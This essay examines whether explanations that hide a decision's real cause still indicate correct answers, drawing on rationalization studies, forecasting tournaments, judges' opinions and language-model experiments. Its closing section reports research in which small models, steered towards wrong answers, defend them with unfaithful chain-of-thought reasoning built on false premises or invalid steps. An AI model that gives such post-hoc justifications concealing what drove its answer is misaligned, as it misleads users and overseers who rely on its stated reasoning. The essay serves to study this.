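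Stanford and colleagues also describe experiments in which people's beliefs became more consistent but less accurate. People thought that a child left alone was in more danger if the parent had gone to meet a lover than if the parent had gone to work, even though the child's circumstances were identical. Stanford and colleagues suggest that the main benefit of rationalization is that it makes people predictable, and therefore more attractive as partners.

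Cushman sees this as a further benefit. He adds that people who work together need shared goals, and that expressing an impulse as a goal may make it easier to share. He also argues that a mind trying to make its beliefs and impulses consistent should change whichever is less reliable. But the people who judged the child's danger seem to have adjusted a factual belief to fit their disapproval of the parent. If predictability is the main benefit, the dog walker's explanation may help others predict where he will walk, even if it is poor evidence about whether the river is dangerous.

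The philosophers Ellis and Schwitzgebel doubt that Cushman has described the usual form of rationalization. In their example, a newsstand cashier gives Dana $20 in change instead of $1. She tells herself that someone who can't count change shouldn't be selling newspapers, and that he sold her a damp paper last week, so she keeps the money. She would think it plainly wrong for anyone else to do the same. Her excuse comes before the action and helps to permit it. If someone refuted the excuse, she would probably look for another, because her real motive is the money.

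Cushman concedes that self-serving cases like Dana's are more typical, and that people often rationalize before they act. So he has described how invented reasons can be informative, but has not shown that most of them are. Dana may be right that the newspaper was damp, but her excuse is very weak evidence that keeping the money was right, because she was looking for any excuse.

Even without a selfish motive, an invented reason can bring out knowledge only if that knowledge shaped the action. Weinberg and Weinberg contrast driving to work, where people get constant feedback, with saving for retirement, where they get very little. They imagine a worker who saves too little because older colleagues do, but who doesn't realize this and gives another reason. The older colleagues have more generous pensions. Knowing the real cause would have made it easier for the worker to notice this difference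 and see the mistake, but the false explanation hides it.

### Who benefits from a false self-explanation?

Some philosophers defend false self-explanations on other grounds. Summers (2016), in *Post Hoc Ergo Propter Hoc*, argues that people who give a reason for an action also endorse that reason as a good one in general. Someone who claims to have bought a book to write in it accepts that wanting to write in a book is a good reason to buy one. Rationalizing therefore helps people work out which reasons they can act on consistently. It also gives their actions more meaning, since "I avoid meat on ethical grounds" means more than "I just don't eat it".

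An unfaithful explanation can even become faithful over time. In Summers's example, someone stops eating meat because their best friend did, but cites ethical reasons. Over time they come to find those reasons convincing and act on them. These benefits go mainly to the speaker, though a listener does learn which reasons the speaker is willing to endorse.

Bortolotti likewise finds benefits in confabulation, along with costs such as the further false beliefs it can lead to. Shoppers who think they chose a nightgown for its softness can see themselves as competent people who choose for good reasons, which would be hard if they knew they had picked it because it was on the right. She argues that this sense of competence helps people stay motivated and reach their goals. However, it doesn't help someone reading their explanation learn about the nightgown.

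The other main benefit she describes comes from conversation, and listeners share in it. People can discuss and challenge a stated reason, while "I chose at random" tends to end the discussion. For example, a colleague of the director who hired Tim over Arya could check the two CVs and find a flaw in the director's stated reason, even without learning what caused the decision.

Listeners can also adapt a reason to their own circumstances. Cushman compares telling someone to eat some cookies with telling them that you eat the cookies because you love the peanuts in them. A listener with a peanut allergy is much better off hearing the second. That would be true even if the speaker ate them out of habit, because the listener still learns that the cookies contain peanuts.

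Conversation corrects a false explanation only if listeners are willing to question it. *Confabulation*, an online discussion of Bortolotti's work, considers a victim of domestic violence who excuses her partner by saying he had too much to drink. Bortolotti hopes that telling others will expose her to different interpretations and eventually help her recognise the abuse. Elly Vintiadis objects that in a society where men commonly beat women, nobody is likely to challenge the excuse.

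## Does the quality of an explanation show whether the answer is right?

Someone who can't check a decision will often judge it by its explanation. This can be sensible even when the explanation is unfaithful, because people who are good at a job tend to decide and explain better. For example, an experienced mechanic might recognise a fault from the sound of an engine, then justify the diagnosis with reasons from a manual. Those reasons did not produce the diagnosis, but a bad mechanic would probably have given worse ones.

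To see how much a customer could learn this way, suppose half of all mechanics are competent. Competent mechanics are right 90% of the time and write a sound rationale 80% of the time. Incompetent mechanics are right 60% of the time and write a sound rationale 30% of the time. Suppose also that mechanics of each kind write sound rationales as often for wrong diagnoses as for right ones. A customer who has seen only the diagnosis should put the chance that it is right at 75%, halfway between 90% and 60%.

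If the rationale is sound, the chance that the mechanic is competent rises from 0.5 to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3) = 0.73. The chance that the diagnosis is right is then 0.73 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.6 = 0.82. If the rationale is flawed, the chance that the mechanic is competent falls to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.7) = 0.22, and the chance that the diagnosis is right falls to 0.67.

This calculation doesn't depend on whether the explanation is faithful, but it does require competence to affect both the explanation and the answer. The mechanic's skill affects both. The manager who hired a friend may also understand the job well enough to write a thoughtful memo, but that understanding played no part in the hire. The board can conclude that the manager is competent without becoming any more confident that this hire was right. To judge the hire, it would have to rely on the facts in the memo.

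Even when the condition holds, no number of good explanations can raise the chance that a mechanic's diagnosis is right above 0.9, because the explanations are only signs of competence and competent mechanics are still wrong one time in ten. Several explanations from the same mechanic get the customer closer to that limit. If seven out of ten are sound, the mechanic is competent with probability 0.96, and the next diagnosis is right with probability 0.89.

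The signal also depends on incompetent mechanics being bad at explaining. If they learned to write sound rationales 70% of the time without getting better at diagnosis, a sound rationale would raise the chance that the diagnosis is right only from 0.75 to 0.76.

### Forecasters and their reasons

Forecasting tournaments are a good place to test whether better explanations accompany more accurate answers, because people write down their reasons and events later show who was right. In a 2019 tournament, forecasters predicted whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer-range missile that summer. One wrote that Kim goes to great lengths to get attention when he feels ignored. Another noted that the last known launch of this kind was in 2017. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, found that the best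 forecasters made more comparisons with past cases, as the second forecaster did, and engaged more with opposing views. Training and teamwork, which make forecasters more accurate, also made their rationales more like those of the best forecasters, as one would expect if skill contributes to both accuracy and the quality of rationales.

A later and much larger analysis, *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026), used 55,463 forecasts, each with a written rationale, from a geopolitical tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. The median rationale was 35 words long. The language model GPT-4o scored each rationale from 0 to 2 on sixty patterns of reasoning, such as using statistics from past cases or presenting evidence for only one outcome. The researchers had predicted in advance whether each pattern would go with good or bad forecasts.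 They then used a statistical model to combine the scores into a single measure of quality.

They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 0.7 for an event that happens scores 0.09, and lower scores are better. Because some questions are harder than others, they compared each forecast with the median of the 11 forecasts before it.

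The correlation between the quality of a rationale and the accuracy of the forecast was 0.19, which is weak but about three times the 0.06 found with older methods of text analysis. When the researchers averaged over a forecaster's whole season, the correlation rose to 0.51. Luck explains much of the difference, because it evens out over many forecasts. A forecaster who correctly gives an event a 10% chance will still look wrong the one time in ten that it happens. More than 90% of the patterns that had a statistically significant correlation with accuracy went in the predicted direction.

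The scores were better at identifying weak forecasts than the very best ones. Karvetski and colleagues sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by the quality of the rationale. Forecasts in the worst group scored an average of 0.13 worse than the crowd, compared with 0.04 worse in the third-worst group. Accuracy then barely changed, improving by 0.01 across the middle three groups and 0.02 across the top three. Forecasters' season averages followed a similar pattern, but accuracy still rose noticeably in the higher groups. A poor rationale is therefore a useful warning, but for a single forecast, an excellent rationale is not much more informative than a decent one. This may be because an obvious mistake can ruin a forecast, while even the best argument can't remove the uncertainty about what will happen.

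A forecaster's track record was a better guide to their overall ability than their rationales were. Accuracy in the previous season correlated at 0.70 with accuracy in the current one, compared with 0.55 for the quality of the current season's rationales. For single forecasts, the quality of the rationale was a slightly better guide than the track record (0.16 against 0.13), and a better guide than the average quality of all the forecaster's rationales that season (0.11). This suggests that a rationale contains some information about the particular forecast as well as the forecaster, which would make it more useful than the mechanics' rationales.

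However, GPT-4o saw the forecast as well as the rationale, so some of the correlation may come from the forecast itself. For single forecasts, the pattern with the largest positive weight was agreement between the two, and the one with the largest negative weight was extreme confidence, which a reader can already see from a forecast of 99%. An informative rationale has to give readers information that the forecast doesn't.

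GPT-4o might also have used training data about what happened between 2011 and 2015 to identify good arguments. To check this, Karvetski and colleagues applied the same scoring model to new forecasts on questions settled in summer 2025, after GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023. The correlations were only slightly lower, at 0.16 for single forecasts and 0.46 for forecasters, so training data about the outcomes can't be the main explanation.

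### Explanations that prove the answer

Some explanations prove that an answer is right, whereas a forecaster's reasons can only show how likely an outcome is. If a mathematician guesses a theorem and finds a valid proof a year later, the theorem is true regardless of what led to the guess. Readers who can follow the proof don't need to know how competent the mathematician is.

An early experiment with language models came close to this situation. Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, gave models short passages of simple statements, such as "Danielle is a student" and "Mary hangs out with Danielle", mixed with distracting ones, and asked them who hangs out with a student. In one version, the models answered first and explained afterwards, so the explanation could not have influenced the answer. Ye and Durrett called an explanation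 factual if both of the statements in it appeared in the passage.

InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, answered 54.8% of 250 such puzzles correctly. It often invented facts to support its wrong answers. The published totals imply that it was right in 120 of the 129 cases where its explanation was factual and 17 of the 121 where it was not. A reader who checked the explanation against the passage could therefore raise their confidence in the answer from 55% to 93% if the explanation was factual, or lower it to 14% if it was not.

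The explanations were less useful when the model wrote them before answering, even though they could then have influenced the answer. The explanation's factuality matched the answer's correctness in 66.5% of those cases, compared with 89.6% when the explanation came second. Three other models showed the same difference. InstructGPT's answers often did not follow from the explanations it had just written, so a true explanation could appear next to a wrong answer. When it answered first, its explanation was nearly always consistent with the answer, and an error in the answer tended to show up as a false statement in the explanation. On harder questions about longer passages, the order made little difference (80.0% with the explanation first and 77.6% with it second).

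Ye and Durrett also used the explanations to correct the model's answers. They went through InstructGPT's five most probable answers in order and chose the first one with a factual explanation. Accuracy rose from 52.4% to 74.8%.

These results are so strong partly because of the type of puzzle. Two true statements that fit the question practically prove the answer, and a simple program can check whether the passage contains them. Most explanations are harder to check. In another task, models judged whether one sentence followed from another, and their explanations often depended on common sense, so Ye and Durrett could only roughly measure how much each explanation overlapped with the original sentence. Combining this measure with the model's own probabilities gave an accuracy of 68.5%, compared with 65.4% for the probabilities alone.

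The models in these experiments are out of date, and newer ones make fewer of these mistakes. But when a reader can check the reasons more easily than the answer, even an explanation that came too late to affect the answer can expose an error in it or show that there isn't one.

### Do readers use the signal well?

Readers seem to judge people by their explanations. Tešić and Hahn (2023) ran five experiments on this, most of them with short dialogues, in *The impact of explanations as communicative acts on belief in a claim*. In one dialogue, Dave claims that the Black Death ended mainly because of quarantines. Some participants also read his explanation that people avoided the infected and stayed at home, while the rich fled to the country. In an experiment with 52 people, explanations like this raised average confidence in the claims from 51% to 62%. They also raised the speaker's average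 reliability rating from 45% to 58%, and this increase in perceived reliability statistically accounted for about 90% of the increase in confidence.

That figure may exaggerate how much people judge a claim by its speaker, since they probably also judge the speaker by whether they agree with the claim. In a later experiment, 11 of the 30 people who rated a speaker on vaccines without reading an explanation mentioned that the claim matched what they already knew. They rated the speaker 86% reliable on average.

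In Tešić and Hahn's largest experiment, with 959 people, an explanation raised confidence by about 11 points when it came from a layperson but only by about 5 when it came from an expert. The calculation about mechanics gives a similar result. If a customer is already 90% sure that the mechanic is competent, a sound rationale raises the chance of a correct diagnosis only from 0.87 to 0.89, because the customer has little left to learn about the mechanic's competence.

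All the explanations in these experiments were good, and the experiments measured people's confidence without testing whether it was justified. Other research suggests that signs of expertise can mislead people. Tešić and Hahn discuss a 2008 study by Weisberg and colleagues in which non-experts found bad explanations of psychological findings much more satisfying if they included irrelevant neuroscience. They suggest that the neuroscience made the explanations seem to come from a knowledgeable source.

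Length can mislead readers in a similar way. In the last season of the forecasting tournament, forecasters used a checklist of good forecasting habits to rate the usefulness of each other's rationales from 1 to 5. Across 5,190 rationales, the average rating correlated with the accuracy of the forecast at only 0.07, compared with 0.23 for the scores based on GPT-4o. The comparison is a little unfair to the raters, who did not see the forecasts. But Karvetski and colleagues found that the raters gave far too much weight to length. The square root of the word count correlated at 0.62 with the ratings and at −0.03 with accuracy. The raters gave almost no weight to extreme confidence, which was the clearest warning sign of a bad forecast. They also often disagreed about which rationales were good.

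Forecasters who wrote more on average were also somewhat more accurate, with a correlation of 0.24, so length was of some use for judging people. Thorough people tend to write more, but this doesn't mean that a person's longest rationale supports their best forecast.

Readers did better in the more recent set of forecasts, where they rated how helpful each rationale was for updating their own forecasts. Their average ratings correlated with the accuracy of single forecasts at 0.19, slightly higher than the GPT-4o scores at 0.16. They still favoured longer rationales, and the GPT-4o scores were still better for identifying good forecasters (0.46 against 0.33). Readers can evidently judge accuracy from rationales to some extent, but how well they do so varies a lot between settings.

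### Why good explanations help more than bad ones warn

A reader who used explanations perfectly would benefit even from bad ones, because a weak argument is a reason to doubt the answer. Graeber, Roth and Schesch (2026), in *Explanations*, found that people mostly miss this benefit. They asked people 15 questions about finance, such as whether actively managed investment funds do better than passively managed ones, and collected more than 6,900 spoken explanations. Speakers could earn a bonus if a listener then answered correctly, so they had no reason to mislead anyone.

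The listeners first answered each question themselves, then learned a speaker's answer and could change their own. Some also heard the speaker's explanation. Since every listener knew the speaker's answer, comparing the two groups shows what the explanation added.

In the first version of their paper, from 2024, Graeber and colleagues report that accuracy rose from 55.4% to 59.5% among listeners who learned only the speaker's answer, and from 55.2% to 62.7% among those who also heard the explanation. All of the extra benefit came from listeners who had started with a wrong answer and met a speaker with the right one. They switched to the speaker's answer 55.8% of the time with an explanation and 42.8% without. Explanations made almost no difference to listeners who had started with the right answer and met a speaker with a wrong one. They switched 22.9% of the time with an explanation and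 23.1% without.

The arguments made by speakers who were wrong gave listeners plenty of reason to be suspicious. The table shows the strongest type of argument in the explanations each group of listeners heard.

| Strongest type of argument | Speaker right, listener wrong | Speaker wrong, listener right |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 55.8% | 4.7% |
| Fallacious | 10.5% | 51.0% |
| Irrelevant | 17.7% | 22.6% |
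| None | 16.0% | 21.8% |

Speakers who were right gave sound arguments about 12 times as often as speakers who were wrong, and fallacious arguments about a fifth as often. This difference would be very useful to a listener who could tell sound arguments from fallacious ones, but doing so often requires the knowledge that the listener lacks. In a 2025 appendix, Graeber and colleagues give an example of a speaker who compared a fund to a plant that grows better with more care. Many listeners could probably see that this argument was weak. The flaw in saying that active managers can react quickly to the market is harder to see, unless you know that they find the market hard to predict and that their fees reduce what investors earn.

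That argument appeared in 57.2% of the explanations for the wrong answer to the question about funds and in 2.9% of those for the right answer. Anyone who knew these figures would treat the argument as strong evidence that the speaker was wrong. Yet listeners who started with the right answer became more than 20 percentage points more likely to switch to the wrong one when they heard it.

Listeners relied heavily on how rich an explanation was, meaning how detailed, well structured and articulate. Explanations for right answers were richer on average, so this often led listeners to the right answer. But in the second version of the paper, Graeber and colleagues report that listeners followed richer explanations more often whether or not the answer was correct. In another experiment, the researchers varied only the richness of the language, and independent judges confirmed that the arguments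 stayed the same. People still followed the richer versions more. The researchers estimate that richness accounts for about 60% of the difference between how well truths and falsehoods spread.

Richness may be a much worse guide when speakers want to persuade. Graeber and colleagues warn that its relationship with truth could weaken or even reverse, and note that political conspiracy theories can be very elaborate. The same concern applies to someone who is hiding the real reason for a decision. For example, a manager who has hired a friend has more reason to write a long, polished memo than a manager who picked the best candidate.

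### Would the link survive if the explanations were unfaithful?

The studies of forecasts, puzzles and financial questions measured whether answers were right, but none established which explanations were faithful. Karvetski and colleagues acknowledge that some of the rationales they studied may be post-hoc justifications that don't reflect how the forecaster reasoned, but nobody knows how many. The studies therefore show that the quality of an explanation correlates with correctness across a mixture of faithful and unfaithful explanations, and the faithful ones could account for the entire correlation.

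Suppose that half of the mechanics' rationales are faithful, and that these are sound with probability 0.8 or 0.3, depending on the mechanic's competence, as before. The other half are unfaithful and are sound with probability 0.55, regardless of competence. For a customer who can't tell which kind they are reading, a sound rationale raises the chance of a correct diagnosis from 0.75 to 0.78. If the customer finds out that the rationale is unfaithful, the chance goes back to 0.75. A researcher who studied all the rationales together would find a positive correlation between soundness and correctness, even though the two are unrelated among the unfaithful ones.

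Ye and Durrett's experiment comes closest to ruling this out, because InstructGPT gave its explanations after its answers. But a post-hoc explanation can still be faithful. The model may have used the statement about Danielle to work out the answer and then repeated it in the explanation.

A better test would start with decisions whose causes are known, which planted hints make possible for language models. Researchers could collect the cases in which a hint changed the model's answer but the explanation didn't mention the hint, then check whether better explanations were still more likely to accompany correct answers. They would need to include both correct and incorrect hints, because with only one kind, the answers that followed a hint would all be correct or all be incorrect.

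Whether a better explanation indicates a right answer probably depends on the hidden cause of the decision. An experienced mechanic can often tell what is wrong with a car from the sound of its engine, and the same experience may help the mechanic explain the fault. If a garage instead tells its mechanics to recommend a new gearbox to every tenth customer, the best mechanic will probably write the most convincing rationale, but that mechanic's customers are no more likely to need the gearbox.

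## Does having to give reasons limit what can be decided?

If a garage wanted to sell a new gearbox to every tenth customer but had to show each of them the worn part, the mechanic would have to drop the recommendation whenever the old gearbox was sound. The garage's motive would be the same, but customers who were told they needed a gearbox would have more reason to believe it.

Judges work under a similar requirement when they have to publish an opinion, the document that sets out a court's reasons. Suppose a judge always wants landlords to win against tenants, and the landlord is legally in the right in half of the cases. If the judge didn't have to give reasons, every landlord would win, and a ruling for the landlord would be right half the time. Now suppose the judge can rule for the landlord only by writing an opinion that other lawyers would accept, and otherwise rules for the tenant.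 The judge can write such an opinion in every case where the landlord is right and in 40% of the cases where the landlord is wrong. A ruling for the landlord is then right with probability 1 / (1 + 0.4), or about 0.71.

The opinion is still unfaithful because it leaves out the judge's preference for the landlord. Its reasons played a limited part in the ruling, since the judge would have ruled for the tenant without them, but they are not why the judge wanted the landlord to win.

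A reader who knows about the requirement can put the chance that the ruling is right at 0.71 before opening the opinion, whereas the loan officer's automatic approvals carried no information. Reading the opinion may then change that estimate. Suppose that passable opinions for the wrong side always depend on a disputed reading of the law, while only a quarter of passable opinions for the right side depend on one. An opinion without a disputed reading then shows that the ruling is right, and an opinion with one lowers the chance to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.4) = 0.38.

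### Why the defence of a false conclusion has a flaw in it

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. Any argument for a false conclusion must therefore contain a false premise or an invalid step, and a reader who could check every premise and step would find the error.

For example, suppose the law requires 30 days' notice before an eviction and a landlord gave 20. A judge who wants to uphold the eviction can write that the landlord gave 30 days, write that the law requires only 20, or state both numbers correctly and uphold the eviction anyway. A tenant who has the landlord's letter and the statute can catch any of these errors.

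An argument for a false conclusion must contain a flaw, but a reader may not find it. Finding a flaw also doesn't prove the conclusion false, because people defend true conclusions badly too, and few everyday arguments are valid. Every sentence in a manager's memo about hiring a friend can be true and the hire can still be a mistake, because the argument depends on an unstated assumption that no rejected candidate was better. A reader can easily spot that gap, but most memos about good hires have the same one, so it is very weak evidence against this hire. A flaw counts against a decision only to the extent that it is more common in defences of wrong decisions than of right ones.

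Other premises are hard to call true or false. If the law required "reasonable" notice, the judge could write that 20 days was reasonable, and the tenant could disagree but couldn't disprove it by counting the days.

### Reasons people need for themselves

People seem to need a passable justification even when nobody else will read it. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) reviewed decades of research on how wishes affect beliefs and concluded that people who want to believe something try to build a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and adopt the belief only if they can "muster up the evidence". Someone who wants to think they will do well academically may remember more successes than failures, then theorize that their personality suits academic work. When people meet strong arguments for a conclusion they dislike, they often have to accept it.

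So a belief that someone wanted to hold is still some evidence that they could find support for it, though perhaps not much. Kunda adds that people don't notice they are searching only part of what they know, or that they might be able to justify the opposite conclusion on another occasion.

Kunda also discusses experiments in which people expected to have to justify their judgments to others. In a simulated murder trial, this expectation made people less likely to give too much weight to the evidence that came first. But in related experiments, it helped only when people learned of the requirement before they saw the information. Learning of it afterwards, but before giving their judgments, made no difference. The expectation apparently changed how people took in the evidence, and did little to stop them from defending an impression they had already formed. In another experiment, it made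 judgments worse, as people who expected to justify their predictions about a person were more easily swayed by irrelevant details.

### What judges leave out

Experiments with real judges show that an acceptable opinion can omit a factor that influenced the decision. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a real appeal from an international tribunal. The researchers varied a weak precedent (an earlier ruling with some bearing on the case) and legally irrelevant personal characteristics of the defendant. Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more. The precedent had no detectable effect, but judges upheld one defendant's conviction at a rate 45 percentage points higher than the other's. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and other legal and policy considerations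 but never mentioned the defendant's characteristics.

A reader who took these opinions as an account of why the judges decided as they did would have been badly misled. In this experiment, having to give reasons did not stop an irrelevant fact from changing the outcome. The judges had nearly the same legal materials, and they wrote acceptable reasons whether they upheld the conviction or overturned it.

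Spamann and Klöhn had only 32 judges, however, and later experiments produced less dramatic results. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, had 61 federal judges decide a car accident case and found no evidence that sympathy for one side affected them. They also found at best weak evidence that the law affected the judges, or that a rule, such as a speed limit, constrained them more than a standard, such as a duty to drive carefully. Spamann et al. (2021), in *Judges in the Lab*, gave an international criminal appeal to 299 judges from seven countries. The researchers could barely detect an effect of precedent, and estimated that it was smaller than the effects of irrelevant facts about the defendant and of sentence lengths that they had planted in the materials.

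The 45-point difference therefore looks like a poor guide to how strongly irrelevant facts usually sway judges. The finding that the law had only a weak influence has held up better, which counts against the view that legal reasons cause rulings. But each of these experiments varied only a small part of the law in a single case, so none shows that judges would ignore a clear statute.

Judges can also leave out a legitimate legal reason. China's Supreme People's Court forbids courts to cite earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment, except for a few official "Guiding Cases". In one survey of 130 Chinese judges, more than 60% said that earlier cases had little or no influence on their decisions. *Precedent and Chinese Judges* (Liu, Klöhn and Spamann, 2019) tested that claim with 48 judges, using an appeal adapted from the war crimes case of a Yugoslav general. The general had supplied an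 army that he knew was committing atrocities. The judges had to decide whether that was enough to convict him of aiding the crimes, or whether the law also required that he had directed his help specifically at them.

Each judge received one of three precedents. Of those whose precedent strongly favoured the general, 60% overturned the conviction, compared with 14% and 18% of those who received the two weaker ones. The judges spent about three times as long reading the precedent as the statute, and 68% opened the precedent first, but only 29% mentioned it in their reasons. The size of the effect is uncertain because the seven-country study, which included China, barely detected any effect of precedent overall.

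If the judges did follow the precedent, they left out of their opinions a cause that a lawyer would have approved of. A rule about which reasons a judge may cite can change what the judge writes without changing what the judge decides. Learning of this omission would be no reason to think worse of the ruling, but learning that the defendant's personal characteristics had influenced it would be a good reason to doubt it.

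In real life, the trial judges convicted the general and the appeal judges overturned the conviction in a controversial decision, so competent lawyers had already written opinions on both sides. A judge can justify either ruling in a case like that, so we can learn little from the results about whether a judge could have justified a ruling that nearly every lawyer would reject.

### Opinions that "won't write"

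Judges often say that writing limits what they can decide. Patricia Wald, a longtime US federal appeals judge, describes this in *The Rhetoric of Results and the Results of Rhetoric* (1995). After judges have read the briefs, heard the arguments and agreed on a result, one of them writes the opinion. Wald says it is not so unusual for that judge to change the rationale, or even the result, because "it just won't write".

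Wald also admits that much of this writing is post-hoc. She says judges decide the outcome and then tell the story so that the outcome looks like the necessary consequence of the law and the facts. They can't ignore the law or the lower court's findings, so what they can decide depends on how far they can reasonably mould both into a coherent story. A skilled storyteller can mould them further, so a very well written opinion from a skilled judge may be weaker evidence that the ruling was right than a plain one from a judge who couldn't have defended a bad ruling.

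Colleagues are a further check on an appeals court, because at least one other judge has to agree with an opinion before it can bind later courts. Wald says that when several rationales would support a result, the one that wins a majority goes into the opinion, even if the writer prefers another. The published reasons may therefore be nobody's real reasons, but at least one other judge has accepted them and might have rejected the writer's own, especially if the two usually disagree. The drawback is that the writer may skip an issue on which the judges differ, or cover it only with a phrase about other arguments not meriting discussion.

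Many decisions avoid most of this scrutiny. Federal appeals courts issue unpublished opinions, which are typically short and don't bind later courts. Wald reports that these made up about 74% of opinions in the year to September 1994, and *Is Unpublished Unequal?* (Brown, Ford and colleagues, 2022) reports more than 87% for a recent five-year period. Wald has seen judges agree on an unpublished result to avoid a debate about what the law was. She thinks that explaining a settled result within hours, with no concern for later cases, doesn't lead judges to reconsider it. A reader can therefore infer much less from the existence of an unpublished opinion.

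Wald's first-hand account can't show how often a bad ruling fails to "write", or whether writing is what stops it. *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (Liu, 2018) tested the effect of writing reasons in an experiment with Chinese judges. The details here come from an earlier version of the study, in the dissertation *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior* (Liu, 2016). In the case the judges read, three men robbed a woman in her car and fled on a motorcycle. She chased them and hit the motorcycle, fatally injuring one of them. The judges had to decide whether she had acted in legitimate self-defence or was guilty of manslaughter. Half of them also read that the stolen money came from a bribe she had solicited that day, which another court would deal with separately and which should have made no difference.

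Some judges decided straight away, some wrote down their reasons first, and some had to wait one minute first. The table shows the average sentence in years.

| Procedure | Bribe mentioned | Bribe not mentioned | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide straight away | 2.04 | 0.74 | 1.30 |
| Write reasons first | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Wait one minute first | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.33 |

Writing reasons first reduced the effect of the bribe by about three-quarters, without making judges less responsive to everything. In a second case, a theft, some judges learned that the defendant had a recent conviction for the same crime, which Chinese law treats as a ground for a longer sentence. Learning this added roughly a year to the sentence under all three procedures.

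But the one-minute wait worked just as well, and the judges who waited wrote nothing, so the difficulty of finding a passable rationale can't explain their improvement. Having more time to think can explain it, and writing may have helped mainly because it takes time. Judges who wrote first spent an average of 322 seconds on the case, compared with 284 for those who waited and 206 for those who decided straight away. Both slower groups were also less confident in their decisions, which would fit with their having begun to doubt a first impression. The evidence is thin, though. With 145 judges spread over six groups, the reductions in bias were only borderline statistically significant, and the wait did not bring the conviction rates closer together.

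Another of Liu's experiments compared judges who wrote their reasons before deciding with judges who wrote them afterwards. In the case they decided, a poor man rushing his pregnant wife to hospital on a motorcycle had injured someone, and the law required him to pay more than he could easily afford. Full compensation was ordered by 24 of the 37 judges who wrote their reasons first, compared with 14 of the 44 who gave the verdict first. Everyone had to give reasons, so the order made the difference, much as in the experiments Kunda reviewed. Courts that reject reasons supplied after a decision have a related concern. Liu points out that Spamann and Klöhn's judges wrote their reasons after deciding, which may be one reason why irrelevant facts influenced them so much.

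The published version of the study adds an experiment in which judges delegated the writing, and Liu found that this reinforced the bias. Judges who delegate don't have to face the weak points in their own argument, and they may feel freer to follow an impulse if someone else will have to defend it. Wald reports that most judges she knows let their law clerks write the first draft, although she thinks few are swayed by a clerk's prose. If a decision can't be justified in writing, the clerk will be the first to find out, and may be reluctant to tell the judge.

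Writing reasons doesn't always reduce bias. In *Reasons Pro et Contra as a Debiasing Technique in Legal Contexts* (2018), Zenker, Dahlman and colleagues asked Swedish judges whether a witness's conviction for weapons offences made him less credible in an assault trial. Some judges first had to list reasons for and against. Among 239 professional judges, 21% of those who made the list counted the conviction against the witness, compared with 24% of those who did not. Among 372 lay judges, the share was slightly higher with the list (39%) than without it (37%). The professionals showed little bias to begin with, so the list had little to correct.

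### How to justify a biased ruling

If judges can be biased and still write acceptable opinions, the bias must affect some step of their argument. Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, studied which steps it affects. In experiments with Chinese judges, they first confirmed that improper factors influenced rulings, then examined how the judges justified those rulings. The judges interpreted legal standards and concepts to suit the ruling, changed which law they applied, found or denied that an event was caused by another or was foreseeable, and drew different conclusions from the same facts.

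In the robbery case, for instance, a judge who dislikes the woman can write, without inventing a witness, that chasing the men was an excessive response or that she should have foreseen a death. A judge who sympathises with her can deny both. The argument depends on these premises, but a reader can't disprove either one the way a tenant can show that 20 days is less than 30.

Liu and Li conclude that their findings cast doubt on whether written reasoning guarantees transparency. That seems right if the reader wants to know what influenced the judge. But the findings are also of some use in checking whether the ruling is correct, because they show which steps to distrust. If an opinion would reach the same result without its judgments about what was excessive or foreseeable, a bias would have had little chance to affect that result.

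Concern for fairness, as well as bias, can pull judges away from the law. In *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, Katz and Zamir (2025) designed four preregistered experiments around hard cases, in which the formal rule conflicts with what seems fair. Having to give reasons kept judges closer to the rule in the case of Liu's motorcyclist, but it may not always do so. A judge can openly argue for fairness, though not for dislike of a defendant, so a judge who wants to depart from a harsh rule may find the opinion easy to write.

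### Language models with a wrong answer to defend

Researchers can do something similar to planting a verdict in a language model, though they can't do this to a judge. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) gave five small models four types of yes-or-no questions: spotting anachronisms, judging whether a sentence about sport was plausible, judging whether an action was socially acceptable, and solving short logic puzzles. Each model wrote out its reasoning before answering.

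The researchers recorded each model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, just before the reasoning began. They averaged these lists over the questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted one average from the other:

w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

They then measured how closely the activity on new questions lined up with w. This predicted the final answer with a score above 0.9 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) in nearly every test on the three tasks other than logic. On the logic puzzles, the scores were only 0.69 to 0.88. Written reasoning also helped the models most on these puzzles, so the models were probably working out more of the answer as they wrote.

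A model can lean towards an answer from the start and still abandon it when the text in front of it supports another. When researchers replaced a model's reasoning with three dots, it usually gave the same answer as before. When they replaced it with similar reasoning for the opposite answer, all five models changed more than half of their answers about anachronisms. This is a little like a judge changing a decision after finding that they can't write an opinion to justify it.

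Cox and colleagues wanted to see how a model defends a wrong answer. They took questions the model had answered correctly and added a multiple of w to its internal activity as it wrote, which pushed it towards the opposite answer. The model often switched its answer, much more often than after a push of the same size in a random direction. In one example, a model that had correctly rejected a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi accepted it after the push and explained that Messi is a basketball player.

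Another language model, GPT-5-mini, then checked whether the premises were true and whether the conclusion followed. The table shows its verdicts on a random sample of 200 explanations for wrong answers.

| | Conclusion follows | Conclusion does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| All premises true | 5 | 40 |
| At least one false premise | 47 | 108 |

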